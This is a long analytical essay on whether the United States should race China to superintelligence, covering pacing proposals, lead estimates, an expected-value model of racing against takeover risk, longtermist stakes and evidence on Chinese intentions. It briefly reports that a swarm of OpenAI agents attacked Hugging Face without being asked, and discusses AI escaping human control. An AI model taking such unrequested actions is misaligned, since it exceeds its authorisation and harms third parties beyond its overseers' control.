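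Officials used much stronger language in September 2026. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in Ireland, and Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Both quotations appear in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, which also reports that Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax". Trump's slogan could mean any of the three prizes, from a few years of military superiority to control of the reachable universe. If the danger from AI is a hoax, the seventh premise is easy to satisfy because haste adds almost no risk, but people who take the danger seriously can't defend the premise that way.

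The administration's policy on chips is also hard to reconcile with the slogan. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A government convinced that a lead in AI settles everything would be reluctant to sell its rival any chips that could help it catch up. The United States also has to consider China's ability to restrict the supply of rare earths that American weapons need, but a government that weighs AI against rare earths is treating AI as one important interest among several rather than the only one that matters.

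Bessent made a more modest argument in May 2026. He said it was "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead, and that the lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic likewise expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. This could be true, since a country that expects to lose has reason to accept limits, but such a country could also conclude that the limits exist to keep it behind.

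### From a better model to military domination

Amodei changed his emphasis again in September 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

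Amodei still thinks a Chinese lead would be disastrous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that US companies are "carefully preventing". Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he adds, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he argues that Amodei has left out most of the steps between a better model and domination. A country might lead in mathematics and lag in robotics, or have the best model in September and lose that position in October. A lead would matter if it created a specific gap, such as an ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or repair. The attacker would also have to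 use that ability at scale before the advantage disappeared, against an opponent who was devising countermeasures. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as software.

This is a good objection to Amodei's passage, which goes from a lead to domination in one sentence. It has less force against Aschenbrenner, who describes intermediate steps, including sensors that locate hidden submarines and robot factories that build millions of interceptors. But those steps require superintelligence, rapid industrial growth and, in most of his examples, a lead of years. They don't show that a Chinese model a few months ahead of today's American ones would let China dominate anybody. A defender of Amodei can answer that the gap will matter more once AI does most of the research, so the dispute is then mainly about how fast that transition will be.

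Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay. When Amodei discusses safety, he says AI might escape human control, but when he discusses China, he treats it as an obedient tool of the state. He does mention misalignment in that passage, but only as something that would go wrong in China. His claim that American companies are carefully preventing misalignment is strange, since the essay was prompted partly by an American company's agents attacking targets that nobody had chosen. If control is that uncertain, an American lead is also less valuable than Amodei assumes.

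Bauschard raises a further danger, that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a closing window and act before it is too late.

### Can the United States slow down and stay ahead?

According to Bauschard, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow down by more than that, China could pull ahead.

The rule is simple to apply if China's progress doesn't depend on America's, because each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. A seven-month lead would last 14 months if American developers worked at half speed, and seven months if they stopped completely.

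Amodei's plan is inconsistent by this rule. He hopes that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in the sequel, published on 30 November 2026, that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A one-year delay would use up even a 12-month lead, and a two-year delay could leave the United States as much as 18 months behind. He also wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and says that pacing need not sacrifice it.

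The measures Amodei has taken or proposed are much smaller. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial". Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of his estimate of the American lead. He also wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. If research stopped completely during each wait and China didn't slow, two or three waits could use up a six-month lead. In practice research would continue without the newest model, so each wait would use up less of the lead. These delays seem short enough to preserve the American lead, but it would take many of them to gain a year.

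Many critics think even this is too much. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". Amodei used to concede the point. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

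However, China's progress depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones. The larger figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculated that the leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation (training on the outputs of American models) closes half of that gap. Chinese laboratories also save money by waiting, because techniques that worked in America are cheaper to copy than to discover, and the price of training data falls within months.

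If these estimates are right, slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point. If American laboratories stopped altogether, Chinese ones could still reach the current American level in about seven months, since the models they would learn from already exist. To go beyond that level they would have to rely on their own computing power, and on the same estimates they would pass it only after 13 or 14 months. There is little direct evidence on distillation, so these numbers could be well off, but on these estimates the United States would lose less than a month of lead for every month of delay. ChinaTalk concludes that with limits on computing power or automated research, the United States would lose a sizeable part of its lead but probably not all of it.

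Delaying the release of finished models would sacrifice even less of the lead over China, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to copy. It would also give developers time to test a model before the public gets it. But they would keep building more capable systems in private, so the delay would do little about the danger Amodei describes, of AI improving itself inside a company faster than anyone can understand it.

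If Amodei's plan to stop distillation succeeded, the American lead should grow towards 13 or 14 months, which would leave more room to slow down. But Chinese laboratories that could no longer learn from American models would also no longer slow down when the Americans did, so the United States would lose its lead faster during a slowdown. Supporters of pacing can therefore count on a longer lead or on Chinese laboratories slowing down too, but not on the full benefit of both.

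The remaining way to reconcile the two aims is for China to slow down as well. Amodei's third step has four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The policies that protect the lead make cooperation harder, because Beijing would have to agree to a slower race while Washington was working to keep China behind. The state newspaper *China Daily* described the call for pacing as an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

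In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers computing power the most important American advantage and estimates that the US has nine times as much as China. He argues that measuring the lead in months is a mistake. He proposes that laboratories limit the computing power they use for research while continuing to sell and use AI. A leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead and still match China's rate of progress with part of its resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years.

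Even if China's AI caught up in quality, Parrack says, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers and use some of them for defence. The ratio could be even higher if both countries used the same amount of computing power for research. For example, if the United States had nine units and China had one, and each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack acknowledges that the advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its companies' computing power and the United States could not.

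This is the best argument that the United States can slow down without losing to China, but it assumes that a slight lead in quality would give a rival only a limited advantage. If Aschenbrenner is right that the first superintelligence could cripple an opponent's armed forces within months, having nine times as many weaker systems might not help. The timing of the slowdown then becomes critical, because a country can use up its lead only once. Aschenbrenner would save it for the middle of the intelligence explosion. Amodei wants to start using it now, arguing that current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn how dangerous behaviour arises.

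## Do astronomical stakes by themselves give a reason to race?

Astronomical stakes alone don't give a reason to race, because the size of the future multiplies the value of racing and the value of caution by the same amount. To see this, let the future be worth 1 if our side wins. It is also worth 1 if the rival wins but its control doesn't last, assuming the world eventually recovers. If the rival wins permanently, the future is worth r, the rival-value ratio. An r of 0.8 means that this future is 80% as good as one in which our side wins. If misaligned AI takes over, the future is worth 0.

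The calculation also needs some probabilities. Let d be the chance of AI takeover and p our side's chance of winning if no takeover happens. The permanence probability, q, is the chance that the winner's control, once gained, lasts for good. A rival victory therefore has a probability q of costing 1 − r, which makes the average loss L = q(1 − r). Since the rival wins with probability 1 − p, the expected value of the future is

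(1 − d)(1 − (1 − p)L)

times its size. Racing raises p, and it also raises d, but it does not change how many lives the reachable universe could hold. Whether that number is 10²³ or 10⁵⁸, it multiplies both options and cancels out of the comparison. If racing raises our chance of winning from p to p′, it pays only if it adds less takeover risk than

(1 − d)(p′ − p)L ÷ (1 − (1 − p′)L).

### A worked example

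To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that caution gives our side a 0.5 chance of winning with a 0.10 chance of AI takeover, and that racing would raise the chance of winning to 0.8.

| Chance that control is permanent (q) | Value of the rival's future (r) | Expected value of caution | Expected value of racing if it added no risk | Most takeover risk that racing can add and still pay |
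|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.738 | about 30 points |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.810 | 0.864 | 5.6 points |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.860 | 0.884 | 2.5 points |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.5 points |

In the first row, the rival's rule would certainly last and destroy nine-tenths of the future's value. Racing would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 39%. In the last row, control probably wouldn't last and the rival's future would be nearly as good as ours, so racing would be worthwhile only if it added almost no risk. The future is equally large in all four rows, so the decision depends on how long control could last and how much of the future's value depends on which humans win.

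The limit also depends on how much racing helps. If racing raised our chance of winning only to 0.6, the limit would fall to about 13 points in the first row and 0.2 in the last.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why we should expect racing to add some risk. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers can use each generation of AI for half as long before the next replaces it, so they get less safety research done at every level of capability. We can't infer from this how much risk racing adds.

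The rival-value ratio, r, can also be negative, if permanent rule by the rival would be worse than having no valuable future at all. Racing then becomes much easier to justify. With q = 1 and r = −0.5, it would be justified even if it raised takeover risk by up to 58 percentage points. At r = −1, the good and bad outcomes of caution cancel out, so racing is justified at any takeover risk short of certainty. If r is lower still, caution has negative expected value, so an AI takeover would be preferable to it.

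Someone who accepts such a low r has to accept that conclusion too. A harsh dictatorship makes r negative only if life under it would be so bad on the whole that it would be better if nobody lived it. Even then, a low chance of permanence limits the effect. With q = 0.1 and r = −1, L is 0.2, as in the second row of the table, so racing can again add at most 5.6 points.

### What the calculation leaves out

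The calculation assumes that a rival would control either all of the reachable universe or none of it. A rival that permanently controlled half and left the rest to others would do roughly half the damage, so preventing that would justify roughly half as much extra risk.

The race may also have more than two contestants. An American company that races might take its extra chance of winning from another American company rather than from China. The relevant r is then the value of a future under that other company, which might be close to 1.

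Most importantly, this leaves out the possibility that one side may be more careful than the other. Suppose we change the last row of the table so that the chance of AI takeover is 10% if our side builds superintelligence first and 30% if the rival does. Racing would then be worthwhile as long as it added less than about 8 percentage points to our own risk, instead of 0.5. If it also raised the rival's risk by the same amount, the limit would be about 6 points. Anthropic relies on this kind of argument when it says that Chinese developers take fewer precautions.

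This is a much better reason to race than the size of the prize, and it doesn't depend on the rival having worse values. Even if the two sides' futures would be equally good, racing could add up to 7.5 points to our own risk and still be worthwhile. But our side has to stay more careful than the rival while racing, when its incentive to be less careful is strongest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which would reduce the gain in p and increase the danger from both sides.

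The case for racing also depends on what caution would involve. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) uses a similar inequality to work out when a country would keep to an agreement limiting AI development. The inequality uses the ratio of the value of winning to the value of the agreement, so the absolute size of the future drops out here as well. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country would gain by cheating only if it had at least a 74% chance of winning the race that followed.

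Aarne and Petrie assume that defeat by a rival is at least as bad as catastrophe. They admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that correcting it could make cheating on an agreement more tempting. But in the worked example, a milder defeat makes racing less attractive. The results differ because a country that cheats in their model abandons an agreement under which nobody loses, whereas caution in the worked example leaves the rival with an even chance of winning.

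### When the size of the future does matter

Astronomical stakes matter when racing causes harms that don't grow with the size of the future. The number of people alive today doesn't depend on how many galaxies their descendants could reach, and neither does the harm done by breaking a particular law or promise. If racing improves the expected value of the future even slightly, a large enough future makes that improvement outweigh any such harm.

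In a calculation published in 2013, Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom was arguing for work to prevent catastrophes, but the same arithmetic would justify a war that killed 50 million people if it reduced the risk by that much. Someone who thought racing was the greater danger could equally use it to justify bombing data centres.

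A huge prize magnifies mistakes as much as gains. In the third row of the table, racing gains about half a percent of the future's value if it adds two points of takeover risk, and loses about half a percent if it adds three. Nobody can currently estimate the risk that precisely. A government could therefore sacrifice millions of lives expecting an astronomical gain and cause an astronomical loss instead.

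People who reason this way are also hard to trust if they win. OpenAI's promise to share the benefits of AGI, or the promise Aschenbrenner proposes that the US make to China, gives little assurance if the winner thinks keeping promises doesn't matter compared with the fate of the galaxies.

Many people would say that a large enough benefit does not automatically make it permissible to break a promise or kill innocent people, because rights and promises don't belong in a sum of harms and benefits.

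### Fanaticism

People who accept adding up harms and benefits may still object to fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous gain to the certainty of a merely large one. For someone who maximises expected value, a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 10⁵⁸ lives is worth 10⁴⁶ lives, far more than everybody now alive. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists anti-fanaticism among the ways to resist such gambles and cites the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith as defenders of it.

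Longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, reply that a vast future is not so unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as saying that it would be overconfident to give humans either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

This is a reasonable reply about the size of the prize, but an actor that wants to race also needs a realistic chance of affecting who wins it. A superpower may have one. If racing would raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, the charge of fanaticism is weak. The charge is much stronger against a small company that shifts the odds by one in a million and cites the value of the lightcone to justify ignoring the law.

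### Is the future really worth that much?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, also doubts the astronomical estimates themselves, because they tend to ignore dangers that come later. In *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he first assumes that every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the total to five, a gain of just one century. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand centuries, but removing this century's risk still adds only one.

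Later centuries could be much more valuable than this one if people settle space. Thorstad also considers value that grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 million times as much if it is 0.2%. Persistent risk lowers this value so much because settling space takes a long time. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving for a thousand centuries, roughly the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, is about one in 10⁹⁷.

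In a related criticism, Thorstad argues that Bostrom's change of one-millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

Thorstad also objects that the number of people space could hold is a poor guide to how many will live there. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future births in total. This objection is weaker when the prize is control of superintelligence. Thorstad says that digital minds programmed to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to fill the available space, though he regards the value of creating them as an open question.

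The best longtermist reply is that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", a short period of high risk that will end in lasting safety. *High risk, low reward* shows that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, even if later centuries are no more valuable than this one. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly fail to reach safety anyway.

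Longtermists don't need to be sure that safety is coming, because even a one-in-ten chance of the favourable case would make the reduction worth about 16 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant extinction risk might be well below the 0.1% a year that some economists assume.

Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, greater wealth or settlements on other planets would end the dangerous period soon enough. However, he sets aside the possibility that AI could end it by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks. The winner argument predicts something similar, so his objection is weakest against people who accept that argument. But they then need the winner's control to last. If that single authority collapsed, the rival's rule would not be permanent, and the old dangers might return and reduce the value of the prize.

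Thorstad's objection doesn't settle whether to race either. If later dangers reduce the value of the future equally whoever wins, they reduce the value of racing and of caution by the same factor. If the dangers would be greater under one side, r should account for that difference. His objection matters when someone uses the amount of value at stake to dismiss ordinary drawbacks.

### What if only people alive today count?

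Thorstad thinks even astronomical numbers of future lives might not matter to someone who sees no loss in lives that never begin. For such a person, extinction is terrible mainly because of what it does to the people it kills. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that they would each lose about 40 years of life on average. He thought this harm was in the same broad range as that from poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction very important but not more important than everything else combined.

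Bostrom then argued that the stakes might be astronomical even for people alive today. If there is at least a 1% chance that some of them will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, perhaps for billions of years of experience, the expected benefit could be enormous. He admitted that this might be unlikely. Anyone who objects to fanaticism can object to this argument too, though 1% is not a tiny probability.

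If only present people count, it hardly matters whether a rival's rule is permanent, because rule for the rest of their lives is just as bad for them. This is like setting q close to 1, which makes racing more attractive. But r is probably high too, since most people would rather live under a bad government than die. If a life under the rival were 80% as good as one under our side, racing in the worked example would be worthwhile only if it added at most 5.6 percentage points of takeover risk.

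## Is China racing for the same prize?

China's government wants to lead the world in using AI, but there is little public evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence first. Some Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI or superintelligence, but they have far fewer advanced chips than their American competitors. China may therefore have chosen not to race, or it may be racing as fast as its chips allow. The second premise of the winner argument, that a rival is racing for superintelligence, is much stronger if a shortage of chips is what limits China.

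### How the race story spread in the United States

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026) traces how American technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge University, wrote it with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. A co-author draws on this research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

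In 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square in 2016 to court the Chinese government. In 2018 he told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

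Defence companies used the same argument to ask for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, a data-analysis company that warned of Chinese and Russian AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion over this period, and Scale AI, which gave similar warnings, got a $249 million deal.

These early versions of the story were about markets and weapons. According to Transformer, the claim that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others became popular in Washington only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It reports that some Biden officials then came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Some of the people behind Biden's chip controls had been thinking about these ideas for longer. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched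 existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran.

The companies had reasons to promote the story. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and national security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government patronage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

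However, a claim that benefits a company can still be true. Zuckerberg's motives in 2018 are not evidence of what Chinese laboratories are building now, and Transformer grants that some people who tell the story sincerely believe it. The history is a good reason to distrust what American companies say about China, but showing that China isn't racing requires evidence from China.

### What the Chinese government says it wants

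The State Council's 2017 goal of becoming a world leader in AI was ambitious, but it is not the same as building AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the government's influential advisers doubted it was imminent.

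The government has put its effort into getting people and businesses to use AI. Its main programme, AI Plus, aims to spread the technology through the whole economy. State Council guidelines from August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has the same emphasis. In its proposals for the plan, the Communist Party called for combining AI with industry, culture, public welfare and government, and for taking the lead in industrial applications.

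This fits a pattern that *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces to Deng Xiaoping, who made science and technology the main engine of Chinese development after he came to power in 1978. The economy grew roughly a hundredfold over the next four decades. A government with that experience would want to lead in AI even if it weren't thinking about superintelligence. Bequelin thinks that talk of a "race" hides this difference between China and the United States.

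China could still be racing hard for something else. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military supremacy from economic supremacy, and compares a race for economic supremacy to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. Of the three prizes people call "winning", economic leadership is closest to a few years of superiority, and a long way from permanent rule on Earth. But China could later use what it gained to pursue the larger prizes, because the chips, power stations and engineers needed to run AI in every factory would also be useful for building superintelligence.

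The evidence for this benign picture is also weaker than the number of authors suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both *When the Chips Are Down* and the essay in The Wire China, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work when they conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They add their own argument that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, but a country that had started a secret project would try to hide it.

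### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the chip shortage

Chinese companies have been more open about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has said that AGI is its goal. In a 2024 interview he said that his company was held back by the embargo on advanced chips, not by a lack of money. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, went further in September 2025, telling a conference that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. As evidence against their own view, Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report whose headline began "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

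It is hard to know how much weight to give these statements. Alibaba rents out computing power, so most of the $53 billion could pay for itself even if superintelligence never arrived, and talk of superintelligence pleases investors in China as it does in America. Liang's remark is better evidence because he was explaining what stopped his company from doing more. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models. If the accusation is true, it shows that they want models as good as the American ones, though copying can't put them ahead.

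Those who say China isn't racing tend to compare the Chinese government with American companies. If we judged the United States only by what its government does, we might conclude that it isn't racing to AGI either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves describe the Trump administration as fairly sceptical about AGI, and Rendall and colleagues cite its chip sales to China as a reason to doubt that it has consistently taken a racing posture. American companies are doing the racing, so the fair comparison is between OpenAI and DeepSeek, or Google and Alibaba. These companies' stated aims are much the same. The largest visible difference is that the American companies have far more computing power.

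In most versions of the argument, even a Chinese company that wants superintelligence is not the rival. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear rule by the Communist Party, so they also have to assume that the Party would take control of whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba built. That assumption is reasonable, since Bequelin finds no independent force in China able to resist the state. But it means the Party might gain superintelligence from a race it did not start.

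### How Beijing answered Amodei

When Amodei published his September 2026 essay, Beijing replied mainly to the part about keeping advanced chips from China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only appeared to be about safety.

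These replies are weak evidence of whether China is racing. A government would object to controls on its chip supply whether it wanted the chips for superintelligence or for hospitals, and one that was secretly racing would have good reason to denounce races.

An article that month by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, is more informative because he was writing for readers at home. *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) quotes his list of the threats that AI poses to China. Chen began with political rumours and propaganda that hostile forces could produce cheaply with AI. He then turned to cyberattacks, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs that AI was making software weaknesses much easier to find and exploit. He also listed espionage and "military struggle".

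A minister who thinks this way has a strong motive to match the best American models. He need only believe that American models could damage Chinese infrastructure next year, not that the first superintelligence will settle the future. His fears also give him a reason to limit AI, because the Party does not want anything in China that it can't control. Gardels expects the Party to resist any threat that superintelligent machines pose to its rule.

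### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit in late September 2026 to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), quoting Reuters). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

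The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general. China's agreement to the dialogue therefore doesn't show that it is trying to build systems far more capable than humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese news agency Xinhua used "AI" when it described the leaders' next meeting.

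On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that the two countries would keep competing and should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

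At a summit of Pacific countries on the same day, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and said it would oppose any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Xi had told a conference in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has offered to help developing countries with open-source AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes both men.

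None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become, so both governments could comply with them while racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. The talks do show that the Chinese government is willing to discuss testing and human control, which would help if both sides later wanted to slow down.

### Unwilling or unable?

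It matters for American policy whether China lacks the will or the chips. Suppose China is barely trying, so a cautious United States would have a 95% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and racing would raise this to 98%. Even if the rival's rule would be permanent and very bad, as in the first row of the earlier table, racing would then be worthwhile only if it added no more than about 2.5 percentage points of takeover risk, down from about 30.

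If China wants to race but lacks the chips, the United States has more to fear, but racing is still not obviously its best response. In that case, the chip shortage keeps China behind, so the natural policy is to maintain it. Faster American development would become more valuable if export controls failed or China learned to make enough good chips itself.

American statements and policies could also change China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Chinese advisers who doubt that AGI is near might change their minds if American officials say that the winner takes everything and make the claim more believable by cutting off chip supplies. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already at work, in which American controls provoke Chinese retaliation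 and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Americans reacted similarly to China in 2017, when they read a Chinese plan for industrial leadership as the start of an arms race. Still, Americans have been talking about this race for nine years without provoking any visible Chinese crash programme, so the effect may be slower than these critics fear.

China's lack of a Manhattan Project for AGI doesn't show which reading is right, because either a lack of will or a lack of chips could explain it. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. A government desperate for superintelligence would concentrate scarce chips in one or two laboratories. According to The Wire China, Beijing has instead tried to increase the supply of computing power to both large and small firms, which suggests that the government, at least, has other priorities.

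A better test will come if Chinese laboratories get many more chips, either by buying them from Nvidia or through production at home. If they use the chips mostly to serve customers, the shortage was not what kept China out of the race. If they use them to train much larger models and automate AI research, and the state starts to pool its companies' computers, China probably wanted to race but lacked the chips. It would also suggest racing if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models as they caught up, because publishing helps a company that is behind win users, but a country that expected a decisive advantage from its AI would not share it.

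## How long do leads last, in AI and in earlier technologies?

The best AI model has usually kept first place for only a few weeks, but American companies have been ahead of Chinese ones since at least 2023, by about seven months on average. Both can be true because leads vary in both size and duration. One developer can stay six months ahead of another for years, or overtake it by a few days' worth of progress and fall behind a month later. The third premise of the winner argument requires a lead in AI to become decisive. To do so, the lead must be large enough to give the leader a real advantage and last long enough for the leader to use it.

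### Seven weeks at the top

The most useful measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number for each model. No single benchmark would do, because the latest models get nearly everything right on an old test and old models get nearly everything wrong on a new one. Epoch therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In simplified form, a model of capability C should score

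1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so each point represents about 26 days of progress. Developers can train their models to do well on the tests, a weakness the index shares with other benchmarks.

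By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that from then until June 2026 the lead passed to a new model 17 times, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

These figures overstate how often companies overtake each other, because they count a change of lead even when a company's new model replaces one of its own. When o1 took first place in December 2024, it replaced OpenAI's o1-mini, and the two models led for a combined 194 days. Epoch's dates and scores imply that OpenAI led for nearly all of the period from September 2024 to June 2026, and that no rival held the lead for as long as a month during that time.

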